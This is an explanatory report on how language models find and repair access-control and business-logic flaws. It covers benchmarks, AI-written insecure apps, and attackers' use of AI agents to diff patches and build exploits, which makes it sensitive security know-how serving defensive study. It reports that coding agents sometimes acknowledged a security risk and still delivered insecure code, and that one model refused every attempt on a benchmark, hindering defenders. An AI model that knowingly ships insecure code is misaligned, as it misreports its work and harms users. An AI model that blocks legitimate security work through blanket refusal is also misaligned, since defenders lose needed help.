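A policy translated faithfully from documentation can still be wrong. "Customers may view invoices" probably means their own invoices, but a literal translation would let one customer read another's. Another page of the manual may contain an exception for the accountant. The method also requires documentation, which Felmetsger et al. and Son et al. found to be rare for web applications.

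### Names that don't fit

Code without documentation still contains names. *WitheredLeaf* (Chen, Rong and colleagues, 2024) presents a system, since renamed LineBreaker, that looks for places where a programmer used a valid name but the wrong one. In one program, a line prepared "query_quoted" from "query", and a nearby line prepared "params_quoted" from "query" too, when it should have used "params". A person who reads the two lines together can see at once what the programmer meant, but the program ran without reporting an error, and the mistake remained for about seven years.

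The system hides one name at a time and has a small language model predict it. If the prediction doesn't match the original, a larger model tries, and GPT-4 examines the names that neither model predicted. When Chen and colleagues planted 1,383 wrong names in real code, the larger of the two prediction models predicted a different name for 99% of them. But it also did so for about one in seven ordinary names. Real mistakes are far rarer than that, so most mismatches are false alarms, and GPT-4 has to separate them from the real mistakes.

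On 154 popular Python and C projects, the system found 123 new bugs, and about 24% of its reports were correct. Developers had accepted 27 of the 69 fixes that the researchers proposed. When GPT-4 was used without the two smaller models, fewer than 1% of its reports were correct. These models are now old, and a current one would probably do much better.

In a side experiment, GPT-4 found 39 of 66 planted errors when it read each function as a whole, and 55 when the prompt highlighted the faulty line along with three random ones. So the model missed some errors because it did not focus on the right line, much as undirected agents miss flaws because they never open the right file.

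Names are good evidence of slips, because the surrounding code shows what the programmer was trying to write. A system like this might catch the permission check that Semgrep's agent found, which compared a user with itself. It would not catch the missing check in the invoice page, because every name on that page is correct. A model could still guess a rule from those names, but it would run the same risk as the agent that expected LookupDict to be a dictionary.

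### Learning the rule from comparable software

A rule that is missing from one program may appear in similar programs. *LogicScan* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for such rules in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain. Smart contracts suit the method because many are publicly readable and do similar jobs, such as lending or trading.

One example is Euler Finance, a lending service that lost about $197 million in March 2023. Its users deposited collateral and borrowed against it. One function let users give away some of their deposit without checking whether the rest still covered their debts. A comparable contract makes that check whenever a user withdraws collateral. Nothing in Euler's function looks wrong on its own, and its name suggests a donation, but anyone who knows how lending contracts normally work would expect the check.

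LogicScan collects its rules in advance. Gao and colleagues began with 817,772 Ethereum contracts and kept 43,749 that had run for a long time and handled many transactions. They assumed that heavily used contracts with a lot of money at stake mostly have the right checks. They sorted the contracts into rough categories by words in their names, such as "Pool" or "Vault".

A small language model then lists the checks that each public function makes before it acts. The researchers told it to record only checks that are explicitly in the code. A conventional program counts the checks in the code, and if the model's list has a different number, the model tries again. After four failed attempts, LogicScan skips the function. Different programmers give the same check different names, so the researchers compiled a dictionary of synonyms for the 2,000 most common conditions.

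To audit a new contract, LogicScan looks up to five functions that do the same job in the same category. It keeps a check as a rule only if at least half of those functions make it. A stronger model, GPT-5 in the main set-up, then looks for the rule in the new contract, accepting any code that has the same effect. It also judges whether a missing check is dangerous or harmless.

This approach applies Engler and colleagues' assumption that most code is right to thousands of programs, so it helps even when an application has only one function of a given kind. Unlike the comparison of Java libraries, it doesn't need a second implementation of the same design.

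Gao and colleagues tested LogicScan on contracts that attackers had exploited (DeFiHacks) and on flaws from published audits (Web3Bugs). They compared it with GPT-5.2 without the collected rules.

| Test set | Known flaws | LogicScan: found | LogicScan: false reports | GPT-5.2 alone: found | GPT-5.2 alone: false reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeFiHacks | 70 | 66 | 19 | 43 | 192 |
| Web3Bugs | 134 | 111 | 56 | 52 | 231 |

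Over both sets, LogicScan found 87% of the flaws, and 70% of its reports were correct. Its F1 score was 77.7% over both sets, while the paper's headline score of 85.2% is for DeFiHacks alone. Many of these attacks are well known, so the models' training data may have included descriptions of them. GPT-5.2 could have had the same advantage, but it made more than five times as many false reports as LogicScan. LogicScan also made 18 reports on 200 of the most valuable contracts. The researchers counted all 18 as false because the contracts had survived audits and years of use.

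Of the 75 false reports on the two sets of flawed contracts, 38 concerned contracts whose developers had legitimately chosen a different design. In another 13, the check was elsewhere in the code. In 7, the programming language enforced the rule automatically, and the remaining 17 had other causes.

One of the 38 involved a contract for digital collectibles, whose owners can authorize someone else to manage their items. Most older contracts of this kind don't let owners name themselves as the manager. This one did, which is harmless and complies with the published standard. The best-known reference version has also moved away from the older design. Gao and colleagues argue that a reviewer would still want to know about such departures. That may be true for a contract holding millions of dollars, but someone still has to find out whether the developer intended the departure.

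Voting removes rules that only one or two programs follow. On Web3Bugs, it cut the share of safe functions that LogicScan flagged from 38% to 29%. But it can't help developers whose programs differ from most others for a good reason, such as the three partners who share their invoices. Collecting more programs makes no difference, because their policy is unusual among the programs that the rule comes from.

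The method may also be hard to apply to ordinary business software, because companies keep most of it private. A language model has learned similar rules from the public code in its training data, but it has no record of which programs a rule came from or how many of them follow it. With LogicScan, a developer can look at the other contracts to see why the tool flagged a missing check.

### What a model gains from being told the rule

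In most of these experiments, a missed flaw could mean that the model didn't know the rule, or that it knew the rule but didn't notice that the code broke it. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) separates these two explanations. The researchers had Claude Mythos 5 look for 21 old bugs in widely used programs, first with only the source code and then with a statement of the rule that the code broke.

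Nine of the bugs were in the database SQLite, eight in a library for PNG images and four in two compression programs. According to *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026), the model had to supply an input on which the faulty and repaired versions gave different results. It had three runs for each bug with each method.

Anthropic compared four methods. In code review, an agent reads the code and proposes inputs that might break it. In an informal correctness proof, the model tries to argue that the code always obeys the rule, and a gap in the argument points to a possible bug. In symbolic execution, an engine treats the input as an unknown and calculates which values would violate a condition. Fuzzing runs the program on many varied inputs, here with the model's help.

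| Method | Bugs found without the rule (of 21) | Bugs found with the rule (of 21) |
|---|---|---|
| Code review | 11 | 20 |
| Informal proof | 8 | 21 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 | 13 |
| Fuzzing | 0 | 1 |

The two simplest methods did best, and the table makes symbolic execution look more effective than it was. According to Pogorelec, the model found the 13 bugs in that trial by reading the code, and the engine confirmed only two, so this method also relied mostly on reading.

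The fuzzing result suggests why, since fuzzing found just one bug even when the rule was available. Somebody has to turn the rule into a check that a computer can run, and one of the inputs has to hit the exact case where the code goes wrong. Fuzzing has been very productive for memory errors, which can be detected with a general check that works across programs. A model that reads the code can go straight to a suspicious line and construct an input for it.

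The proofs missed 13 bugs when the rule was not stated and none when it was, so the model could recognize all of these violations when given the rule. This fits the AnonVul results, where failure to infer the rule was the most common cause of failure. The comparison may slightly overstate the benefit of stating the rule, because a rule about a particular feature also points the model to the relevant code. Even so, a development team might improve a model's results more by writing down its rules than by buying more elaborate testing tools.

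Newer models were much better at finding bugs without being given the rule. In code review, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some of the improvement may come from memory, since the bugs became public between 2016 and 2026. Antipov (2026) reports in *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы* that the newer models remembered some of the bugs when asked about them without being shown the code.

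The models can't have remembered flaws that nobody had reported. Antipov writes that they found 316 further bugs in the old versions of these programs. He writes that 189 of these were already known or fixed, and that Anthropic is passing the other 127 to the developers. In separate searches, Claude found a flaw in macOS that let any user change the ownership of system files. It also found one in Caliptra, an open security module for hardware, that let someone swap the firmware after the module had checked it but before it loaded. Apple and Caliptra's developers have fixed both flaws.

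The macOS flaw is a failure of authorization, like the one in the invoice page, but its rule is much easier to infer. Anyone who understands operating systems knows that an ordinary user must not take over system files. A security module that checks firmware is obviously supposed to run the firmware it checked. The rules for the study's other targets are just as widely known. A compression program should give back what the user put in, and a compiler for a memory-safe language should not accept ordinary code that accesses memory the program has already released.

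These results are still impressive, because the developers knew the same rules and overlooked the violations for years. They show that models can work out how a general promise applies to thousands of lines of unfamiliar code. They provide much less evidence about whether a model could discover that Caro is the accountant, because no standard, textbook or similar program contains that fact. If nobody at the company wrote it down, the model would have to ask someone.

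Better verification doesn't remove this difficulty. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. A formal proof is stronger than a review or a test because it covers every case the stated property applies to. But someone has to choose the property, and a proof that only owners can open invoices would be just as valid for the partners' application, where that rule is wrong.

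## Can models write the missing rule correctly?

Fixing a flaw requires specifying more of the rule than reporting it does. A report that Ana can open Ben's invoice is correct if the intended policy denies that request, whether or not Caro the accountant may read every invoice. But a correct fix must give the right answer for every request that reaches the page, including Caro's.

A model can also use inconsistency to report a flaw. If 41 of a shop's 45 administrator pages check for administrator rights, the model can report the other four without knowing exactly who should use them. Liu and colleagues note that this shortcut doesn't work for repairs, and that slightly misunderstanding the policy can introduce new errors or lock out people who need access.

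### How often models repair real flaws

Liu and colleagues built BAC-BENCH (repair), a benchmark of 46 published access-control flaws from six open-source web applications. Twenty of the flaws come from one note-taking application. The models received a description of each flaw and a prose explanation of how someone could exploit it. They tried to repair each flaw three times, without network access. An attempt succeeded only if the patch stopped the known attack and authorized users could still use the feature.

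Eight models repaired an average of 37.68% of the flaws when they had a single turn and saw only the files that the official patch had changed. Two commercial agents could explore the whole application and revise their work. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, repaired 78.99%, and Codex, running GPT-5.5, repaired 76.81%.

Much of this gap comes from formatting errors in the patches rather than mistakes about access control. A patch lists the lines to change and where they are. The standard tool for applying patches rejects any that get these details wrong, and it rejected 37.5% of the single-turn patches. For example, Qwen3.7-Max wrote a plausible repair for one flaw, but its patch declared eight old lines and 13 new ones when there were nine and 16.

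The researchers therefore tried two simple scaffolds. The first shows the model the tool's error message and lets it correct the patch up to five times. The second gives the model a list of the application's files and lets it request any of them before it writes the patch.

| Setup (average of eight models) | Patch applied | Attack stopped | Legitimate use kept | Flaw repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
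| Single turn | 62.50% | 42.75% | 49.46% | 37.68% |
| With error messages | 96.11% | 56.88% | 77.45% | 51.18% |
| With error messages and access to all files | 93.39% | 72.37% | 78.35% | 66.03% |

Claude Opus 4.8 improved the most, from 30.43% in a single turn to 75.36% with both scaffolds. The tool had rejected 58% of its single-turn patches, so the lower score was a poor measure of how well it understood permissions.

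Error messages helped models correct the format of their patches but not the logic. Nearly all patches then applied, but only about half worked. Reading more files helped with some of the remaining errors. In one repair to XWiki, a program for shared documents, Kimi K2.7-Code checked whether an account was marked "disabled", but XWiki records whether an account is "active", which is defined in a file the model had not seen. Being able to read all files mainly helped models stop the attack and hardly changed how often legitimate users kept their access.

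The description of the flaw already names something the application should forbid, so these figures don't measure whether a model can work out a rule from nothing. Most of the flaws also date from around 2022, so the official fixes may have been in the models' training data. Liu and colleagues found almost no exact matches between a sample of the models' patches and the official ones, but a model could reproduce a memorized rule in different code.

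### Which part of the fix goes wrong

Liu and colleagues divide a fix into four parts and ask which ones fail. Position is where the program makes the check, and coverage is how many of the affected functions the patch protects. Mechanism is the code that carries out the check, and content is the rule about who may do what. Of the 2,735 patches that applied and compiled across all setups, 810 failed a test.

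| Part of the fix | Wrong, as a share of all 2,735 patches | Wrong, as a share of the 810 that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 6.0% | 20% |
| Coverage | 10.6% | 36% |
| Mechanism | 18.2% | 61% |
| Content | 23.4% | 79% |

One patch can fail in several ways, so the shares add up to more than 100%. A language model assigned the labels. When three doctoral students labelled 108 of the patches without seeing the model's answers, their majority vote matched its content label in 92.6% of cases, the lowest agreement among the four labels.

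The models usually found the right place for the check, but they often got the rule wrong. Even Claude Code, the best system, had the wrong rule in 19 of its 24 patches that applied and compiled but failed a test. The standard is strict, because a patch also counts as wrong if it blocks the attacker but denies access to administrators who need it.

Some of these errors occurred because the models lacked information about the code. Giving the eight models access to all files cut the share of patches with a wrong rule from 31.6% to 18.3%. With both scaffolds, only 6% of GPT-5.5's patches that applied and compiled had the wrong rule. These models are from the first half of 2026, and newer ones may do better.

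A model can't always default to the rule that only the owner has access. OpenEMR manages patients' medical records, which doctors and other staff have to use. Liu and colleagues cite an IDOR in OpenEMR (CVE-2022-2730) whose fix does not follow the usual pattern for such flaws. In another OpenEMR flaw, any logged-in user, including a receptionist, could write prescriptions for any patient. The right rule there depends on the user's job. Requiring a prescription to belong to the person requesting it would have locked out the doctors.

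Part of the rule may be outside the program's code. To repair a third OpenEMR flaw, DeepSeek-V4 Pro correctly added a check that the user had permission to see patient reports. But it didn't change OpenEMR's settings, which still gave that permission to front-office and accounting staff, whom the official fix excluded.

Models sometimes applied a rule more widely than the maintainers had. Apache InLong, a program for moving data between systems, let users delete data sources that belonged to other people's groups. The official fix in 2023 added a check to the functions for deleting, stopping and restarting a source. Many of the models' patches also added it to a function that deletes sources in bulk, which the maintainers had missed. Liu and colleagues confirmed that this function was vulnerable and reported it, and the maintainers fixed it in June 2026.

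Nobody had told the models to look at that function, so this is good evidence that they read the surrounding code carefully. It is weaker evidence that they can infer a rule, because the description of the original flaw had already made the rule fairly clear, and the models only had to notice that it applied in one more place.

Five of the maintainers' 46 official fixes also failed the same tests. If the other 41 passed, the maintainers succeeded about 89% of the time, compared with 79% for the best agent. For each of the five failures, at least one model wrote a patch that passed. Studies that treat the official fix as the record of what maintainers wanted therefore count some of the maintainers' mistakes as intended behavior.

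### What tests of legitimate use can miss

Of the 2,094 patches that stopped the attack, 169 (8%) failed the test of legitimate use, often because the new restriction was too strong. The true share of patches that break legitimate use is probably higher, because each test tries only a few of the requests the application should allow.

In the invoice example, only a test that has Caro open someone else's invoice would reveal what the owner-only fix breaks, and the person writing the test has to know that Caro is allowed to do this. Five tests would cover every permitted request here, but a real application has far too many combinations of users, records and actions to test them all.

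Security experts wrote the tests for BAC-BENCH (repair) with help from language models, and confirmed that each one passed on the original application. This shows that the tested use was possible before the repair, but not that the tests cover everyone who should have access. If a patch passes, Liu and colleagues count it as correct in all four parts, so a patch that passed with the wrong rule would raise the success rate and lower the reported share of wrong rules.

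A small mistake can make a fix too restrictive. One official OpenEMR fix was meant to let patients open only their own appointments. It searched a list of the patient's appointments for the one requested, but treated a match in the first position as no match and refused access. A test that used the patient's second appointment would have passed. The mistake remained in the code for nearly two years.

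The official fix for the prescription flaw checked for the doctors' permission under the wrong name, so it blocked them too. A user complained on OpenEMR's forum in May 2023, and the maintainers corrected the fix the next day. People often complain when they lose access they need, but someone whose invoice a stranger has read may never find out. A team that installs a model's patch might therefore learn from its users that the patch is too strict, though relying on their complaints could be dangerous in a hospital.

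Having models write the tests doesn't remove the problem. *Reparo* (2026) has models write access-control policies from the evidence in a project's files, and compares the policies' decisions with tests that models generated independently. If the policy and the tests both treat invoices as private, they will agree and still be wrong about the three partners who share theirs.

### Blocking requests without changing the code

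If a company can't repair an application, perhaps because it doesn't have the source code, it can put a tool such as Ndebugre's BACGUARD in front of the application to block forbidden requests.

BACGUARD compares the caller with the record's owner, and also checks whether the caller is an administrator and what kind of access the page requires. Ordinary code makes the decision from these facts. BACGUARD takes the owner from the database, so callers can't change the result by claiming ownership in the request.

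In the "hybrid" version, a language model decides only the cases the facts don't settle, and checks some responses for other people's data. Ndebugre compared it with three alternatives on the main test application.

| Guard | Attacks wrongly allowed | Legitimate requests wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional web firewall | 60% | 25% |
| One language-model agent | 17% | 7.9% |
| Several specialized agents | 0% | 0.7% |
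| Hybrid | 0% | 0% |

This test repeats a small set of requests many times. In a broader test with scripted users, the hybrid version blocked none of 1,732 legitimate requests. Without a language model, BACGUARD missed one of the five attacks, the one in which an allowed page returned other users' data.

When Ndebugre gave the same facts to a standard program for evaluating access policies, the program made the same decisions about incoming requests as BACGUARD's own rules. A conventional program can therefore apply the rule easily once it has the facts. The hard part is finding out who besides the owner should have access.

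On made-up databases with various kinds of sharing, a rule that allowed access only to owners blocked three of five legitimate requests. BACGUARD blocked none, because it also reads the tables that record sharing. In Kanboard, a project management program, BACGUARD gave a member access to a task that an administrator had shared with them. In a practice application about cars, it let both the car's owner and the assigned mechanic read a repair report, because the database linked both of them to the report. It could give Caro access in the same way if the database recorded Caro's role.

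If the links are ambiguous, BACGUARD leaves the decision to the application or to a later review. This avoids locking people out, but the application may be missing the check it needs. The version without a language model also allows requests by default when it has no rule for the page. An operator can refuse them instead, but this may block more legitimate use.

### Access rules in code that models write themselves

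A model that builds a new application has only the user's request to work from, without vulnerable code or a security advisory to learn from. Someone who asks for a shop or a message board may not think to say who should see what.

In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) examined 200 publicly accessible web applications that were "vibe-coded", meaning that a person described the software in ordinary language and left nearly all the programming to a coding agent. Coding agents searched the applications for flaws, and two of the researchers reviewed each reported flaw that passed automatic checks. They confirmed 1,186 flaws in 182 of the applications. Broken access control was the largest category, with 339 flaws in 64% of the applications, compared with 199 injection flaws in 54%. The study didn't include comparable applications written by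 people, so it doesn't show whether human programmers would have done better.

Two security companies found a sharper contrast. SecurityWeek's *Vibe Coding Tested* reports that one of them, Tenzai, had five agents build the same three applications from identical prompts. None of the 15 applications had an exploitable SQL injection or cross-site scripting flaw (an injection that runs an attacker's code in another person's browser). The agents handled basic permissions well but did worse as the rules became more complex. According to the summary of Tenzai's talk at AppSec Day Israel (2026), they did worse even though the prompts gave clear and detailed guidance, so not knowing the rules can't have been the only problem.

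The other company, Xint, scanned 28 applications that models had built or rewritten. Its report, *The Top Security Vulnerabilities Generated by AI Code*, lists 434 flaws, of which 88 were authorization flaws, twice the number of injection flaws. In the 27 small applications, authorization accounted for 11% of the flaws, and the models usually remembered simple rules, such as not letting users edit each other's posts. In the one large application, the share was 28%, and someone who managed one message board could also edit another. Xint suggests that a rule becomes harder to apply everywhere as the number of pages grows. This is plausible, but the large application was also a rewrite of an existing program, whereas models built the small ones from nothing. Both companies sell tools for finding flaws.

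It is not clear why Deng and colleagues found so much more injection than the companies did. They studied applications that real users had built with whatever models they had at the time, while the companies mostly tested new applications built under controlled conditions. Injection has well-known, ready-made defences that an agent can use in any application, but an agent can't get the rule for an accountant from a library.

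Some of the missing rules were obvious, however. When Tenzai's prompt did not say that order quantities must be positive, four of the five agents built shops that accepted negative ones. Three allowed negative prices. These are business-logic flaws, but practically every shop forbids both, so the agents needed no special knowledge of this shop to avoid them. SecurityWeek notes that one could also blame the prompt.

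Deng and colleagues attribute 55.5% of the flaws they studied to "hidden security rules", which safe software needs but the user did not mention. Many of these rules are also general, such as storing passwords in a protected form. To see what would make agents follow such rules, the researchers chose 70 flaws of various kinds, restored the code to its state before each flaw was introduced, and asked an agent to build the same feature again. They ran each case three times in each of eight setups.

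| Setup | Runs in which the flaw came back |
|---|---|
| Short request, GPT-5.6 Terra | 25.7% |
| Weaker model, GPT-5.6 Luna | 39.5% |
| Stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol | 26.2% |
| Request says the code should be ready for production | 11.0% |
| Agent also has security instructions | 11.9% |
| Request includes detailed technical instructions | 45.7% |

Telling the agents that the code should be ready for production cut the rate for hidden rules from 24.2% to 6.1%. That request doesn't include any of the rules, so the agents could often supply them but didn't by default. Detailed technical instructions raised the rate, apparently because agents followed them literally and used less of their own judgement. The other two setups, which asked for well-structured code or a review of the changes, made little difference. In 90 of the 434 runs where the flaw came back, the agent acknowledged the risk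 and still delivered the insecure code.

Stating the security requirements also seems to help. Andročec (2026), in *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security*, had a model build six applications twice, once with a list of security requirements and once without, and confirmed 24 flaws in the versions built with the list and 51 in those built without it. The model built each version only once, so chance may explain some of the difference. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) also reports that agents wrote more secure code on two benchmarks when they received the relevant requirements.

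But a model can leave out a rule even when given it in writing. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) describes a system that turns written policies into code. Where a policy limited people to "their own records" or something similar, the generated code omitted that condition in 60% of cases. An automatic check that compared the code with the original wording reduced this to zero. The check can catch a missing condition only if the written policy states it.

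## Does the ability help attackers or defenders more?

A company and a thief can use the same model to look for missing permission checks in the company's billing application, the company before release and the thief afterwards. Security engineers often say the thief has the easier job. Wordfence's *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026) calls this the "Defenders Dilemma", because developers have to fix every hole in their software, while an attacker needs only one. But when a flaw depends on intent, the company has an advantage it lacks with memory errors, because it decides what the software is supposed to do.

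### What a defender can know

A company auditing its own application has the source code, and Duarte and colleagues designed ABSENTIA for this situation. It needs no running copy of the application and no user accounts. An audit costs a median of $44, so a company could afford one before every major release.

Access to source code gives defenders a limited advantage. On AnonVul, agents succeeded in 18% of attempts with the code and 11% without it. Attackers usually don't have the code for a private application, but much web software is open source, and attackers can run the same tools on that code as defenders can.

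An outsider can't easily copy a company's knowledge of its own policy. If a model reports that Caro can open everyone's invoices, someone at the company can write down that Caro is the accountant and include this in the next scan. In Anthropic's test on 21 old bugs, code review found nearly twice as many when the model was given the rule that each bug broke, which suggests that such notes could help a lot. The evidence is indirect because those rules had nothing to do with permissions. Duarte and colleagues tested models that had nobody to ask, so their results don't show how much a developer's answers would improve detection.

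A company gets this advantage only if somebody there knows what the developer intended. The person who designed the billing application may have left, and few developers write such rules down.

Finding a flaw before release is especially valuable when nobody can undo the harm. The OpenReview leak came from a single access-control flaw. After it, the organizers could not tell which reviews the harassment and offers of bribes had already influenced, and closing the flaw quickly would not have made the reviewers anonymous again. Duarte and colleagues do not suggest that AI played any part in finding the flaw.

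### What an attacker can ignore

An attacker doesn't need to know the intended policy. If Ben requests Ana's invoice and receives it, he can see at once whether it contains anything useful, and this test works on every application. A defender who sees the same response has no such general test and must decide whether the policy permits it, which is the hard part.

AnonVul probably understates how useful agents are to attackers, because it counts only the one flaw the researchers chose, while an attacker could use any valuable flaw.

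Attackers also don't need to write a correct fix, so a thief who steals the invoices doesn't have to consider whether Caro can still read them.

Wrong guesses also waste little of an attacker's time. Probably more than half of ABSENTIA's reports are wrong, and someone at the company has to read each one, whereas an attacker's agent can send the request, get a refusal and try something else. A defender can do much the same on a private copy of the application, as Yang, Kang and colleagues did when they reproduced 112 flaws using two ordinary accounts. This quickly removes reports that misread the code, but not reports of intended behaviour, because those requests succeed as well.

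Attempts on a live application carry some risk for the attacker because the server records them. One request for another customer's invoice looks like ordinary use, but 50,000 requests from one account in an afternoon do not, so a thief who wants a single document is much harder to catch than one who wants the whole database. Google Threat Intelligence Group and Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, found that the agent programs attackers now use "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces that make them easier to detect (Markovic, 2026, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*). Google expects these programs to become stealthier.

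Makers of commercial models try to stop them from helping attackers. GPT-6 Astra refused in all 20 of its attempts on AnonVul. But such refusals also hinder defenders who want to confirm a flaw, and attackers can switch to a model that anyone can download and run privately.

### A patch tells attackers the rule

When maintainers publish a fix for an access-control flaw, the new code usually contains the missing check. An attacker who compares the two versions no longer has to infer what the developer intended.

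Attackers already use AI to study patches. According to Markovic, Google's analysts found an exposed server with a group of agents that compared popular web applications before and after a patch, worked out what the flaw had been, and attacked sites with no human involved. Google says this was the first time it had seen attackers automate the whole process. Markovic doesn't say that any of the flaws depended on intent, and describes the tools attackers now use as capable of exploiting simple vulnerabilities. Defenders also have to deal with many AI-written exploits that don't work.

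Google's figures suggest that patched flaws account for most of the recent growth in attacks. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) gives the example of a flaw that an AI research agent found in remote-access software. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of publication, and five more groups were within seven days. It was an injection flaw, so the rule it broke was never in doubt. A patch for the invoice page would save attackers more work, because it would show them a rule that was missing from the old code.

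A patch can also help defenders find related mistakes, such as the function that Apache InLong's maintainers had missed. An attacker could look for the same kind of oversight.

### A reporter's six-hour search

*I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, 2026) describes how a CyberScoop reporter with no coding experience used two free models to find a serious flaw in six hours. The flaw was in WPIDE, an add-on for the website-building program WordPress. More than 40,000 websites use WPIDE, which manages files and edits code. This flaw also came from an overlooked part of an earlier fix. An outside security company confirmed it within 24 hours of receiving the report.

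The models read code, and Google's Gemini also helped Otto settle on WordPress plugins and suggested ones that handle files. Otto thought this was a good idea because attackers had exploited flaws in similar software on a much larger scale. Gemini then gave instructions on what to install and what to search for, which Otto at first followed without understanding the terms.

The flaw was a cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious web page makes a visitor's browser send a request to another site where the visitor is logged in. Websites normally prevent this by checking that requests came from their own pages. Every site needs this protection for requests that change something important, so recognizing the flaw doesn't require knowing what a particular developer wanted. The attack sends a request the logged-in administrator didn't mean to make, unlike the invoice flaw, which depends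 on what the developer meant to allow.

The code also contained a strong hint about what the developers intended. Otto's technical report, *WPIDE ≤ 3.6.4 — CSRF Nonce Bypass Leading to Unauthenticated RCE (CVE-2026-124251)* (2026), explains that the plugin's developers had tried to fix a similar flaw earlier in the year, but their check covered only one of the plugin's pages. The check showed that they wanted the protection, so the remaining task was to notice where it was missing. The developers released a complete fix nine days after Otto identified the problem.

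Otto concludes that for many kinds of flaw the barrier to discovery "has disappeared". The test supports this for a familiar kind of flaw in a plugin whose code anyone can read. But it is a single success, and people seldom write articles about six-hour searches that find nothing. The test also provides almost no evidence about flaws that depend on the developer's intent.

AI may lower the barrier to attack less for flaws like the one in the invoice page than for memory errors. Exploiting a memory error usually takes rare technical skill, but a customer who notices that invoices are numbered has never needed much skill to try another number. Models can take on the tedious work of examining every page of many applications, which helps both attackers and defenders.

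### Do different models find the same flaws?

A study by Echo, a security vendor, suggests that defenders who scan an application with one good model and fix everything it reports will often leave flaws for attackers to find. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Echo had Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 search the same three open-source projects using the same scaffold. The models produced 446 findings. Echo removed duplicates, false alarms, documented behaviour and problems that an attacker couldn't reach, which left 121 potential issues. Only one of these came from all three models, while 20 came from two models and 100 came from a single model.

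These numbers imply that each model found about 48 issues on average, so a defender who used one of them would typically see about 39% of the 121. On average, two models had fewer than eight issues in common. If an attacker searched with a different model, the defender would already know of only about 16% of the issues the attacker found.

The small overlap also suggests that many issues remain undiscovered. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting how many marked fish turn up in the next. The same calculation gives a total of roughly 300 issues in the three projects (48 × 48 ÷ 7.7), so the three models together would have missed more than half. This estimate is very rough. The true total is lower if each model specializes in a different kind of problem, and higher if all three overlook the same kinds.

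Other tests found much more overlap. On AnonVul, two or more models solved 43 of the 63 flaws that at least one model solved. In Semgrep's test on 27 known IDORs, all five models missed the same 19. One likely reason is that Echo's models chose what to look for in large projects, while the benchmarks scored every model on the same short list. Luck may also explain some of Echo's result, because the same model often finds different things when it searches again. Echo tested two Java libraries and a JavaScript package. Such code seldom has its own user accounts, so the 121 issues probably include few access-control flaws.

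The models did disagree about intent on one issue, a behaviour in a JavaScript package with more than 350 million downloads a month. GLM-5.3 rated it a critical flaw, Mythos rated it high-severity, and GPT-5.6 Sol classified it as documented behaviour, not a flaw. After testing, Echo rated it low-severity. A defender using only GPT-5.6 Sol would have ignored the issue, and one using only GLM-5.3 might have dropped other work to deal with it.

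A company could afford to run all three models, since the searches cost about $355 in total ($303 with Mythos, $30 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $22 with GLM-5.3). Reading the results is the greater burden. The models rated 55 of the 121 issues as high-severity or critical, but testing confirmed only 31 of them at high severity. An attacker with a single cheap model can try whichever findings look most valuable and ignore the rest.

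### Defenders find flaws faster than they fix them

The largest public program for defenders has been short of people to handle its results. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organizations that maintain important software. According to Sucuri's *The Illusion of a Lock* (2026), these organizations found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws in the first phase, and Anthropic said that sorting and fixing flaws was increasingly the bottleneck.

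Mitchell quotes Eylam Milner, a co-founder of Echo, who expects the gap between finding flaws and fixing them to grow. Neither Anthropic's figure nor Milner's forecast is specific to logic flaws. Flaws that depend on intent could well take longer to fix, because someone has to decide what the rule should be before anyone writes the fix.

A long list of unfixed flaws is less alarming if attackers use few of them. Markovic reports that Google had seen attackers exploit 0.23% of the flaws published between January and August 2026.

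That share is low partly because people now publish many more flaws (10,740 in August, up from 5,045 in January). The number of flaws that attackers exploit has also risen, from an average of 10.5 a month in 2025 to 18 a month in the first eight months of 2026, according to Google figures reported by Woollacott (2026) in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*.

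Google's percentage is not specific to logic flaws and could be misleading about them. A flaw in a company's private billing application would usually not enter the public records, because no other company needs to install the fix. Google acknowledges that when AI finds flaws in cloud services, the services often fix them without requesting a public record.

Attackers may also prefer other kinds of flaws. Half of the flaws that Google thinks AI discovered let an attacker run code on the victim's machine, compared with 26% of the rest. Google attributes this to research programs directing their agents at sensitive infrastructure. A criminal who can take over a server has little reason to use a flaw that exposes invoices one at a time, unless they want the invoices.

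### Have criminals used AI to find logic flaws?

Google has documented one probable case of attackers using this ability. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes several established criminal groups that planned to attack many organizations through a previously unknown flaw in a popular open-source tool for administering computers. The flaw let someone who already had a valid password skip the second login step, such as a code sent to a phone. Google told the tool's developers and believes it may have prevented the attack.

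The cause was a hard-coded assumption about trust, which created an exception to the second step that the rest of the code required. Google calls this a "high-level semantic logic flaw" and argues that models are good at finding such contradictions because they can infer what the developer intended.

Google has "high confidence" that the criminals used AI both to find the flaw and to exploit it. Its published evidence is the style of the attack program, which had long explanatory comments, textbook formatting and an invented severity score. This is persuasive evidence that a model wrote the program, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have found it and then asked a model to write the code. Google may also have unpublished evidence.

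The flaw also depends less on intent than the invoice page does. It is a failure of authentication, and nearly every developer who adds a second login step wants to stop people from skipping it. One part of the code contained the rule and another contradicted it, so a reader could notice the problem without special knowledge of the organization. The same report says that leading models still "struggle to navigate complex enterprise authorization logic". Claude Opus 5's results on IDORs suggest that models have improved since May, so this judgement may already be out of date.

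Google has also seen attackers try to make models better at finding logic flaws. Some experimented with a collection of more than 85,000 old vulnerability reports, which can steer a model towards flaws it might otherwise miss. Google doesn't say that these experiments led to an attack.

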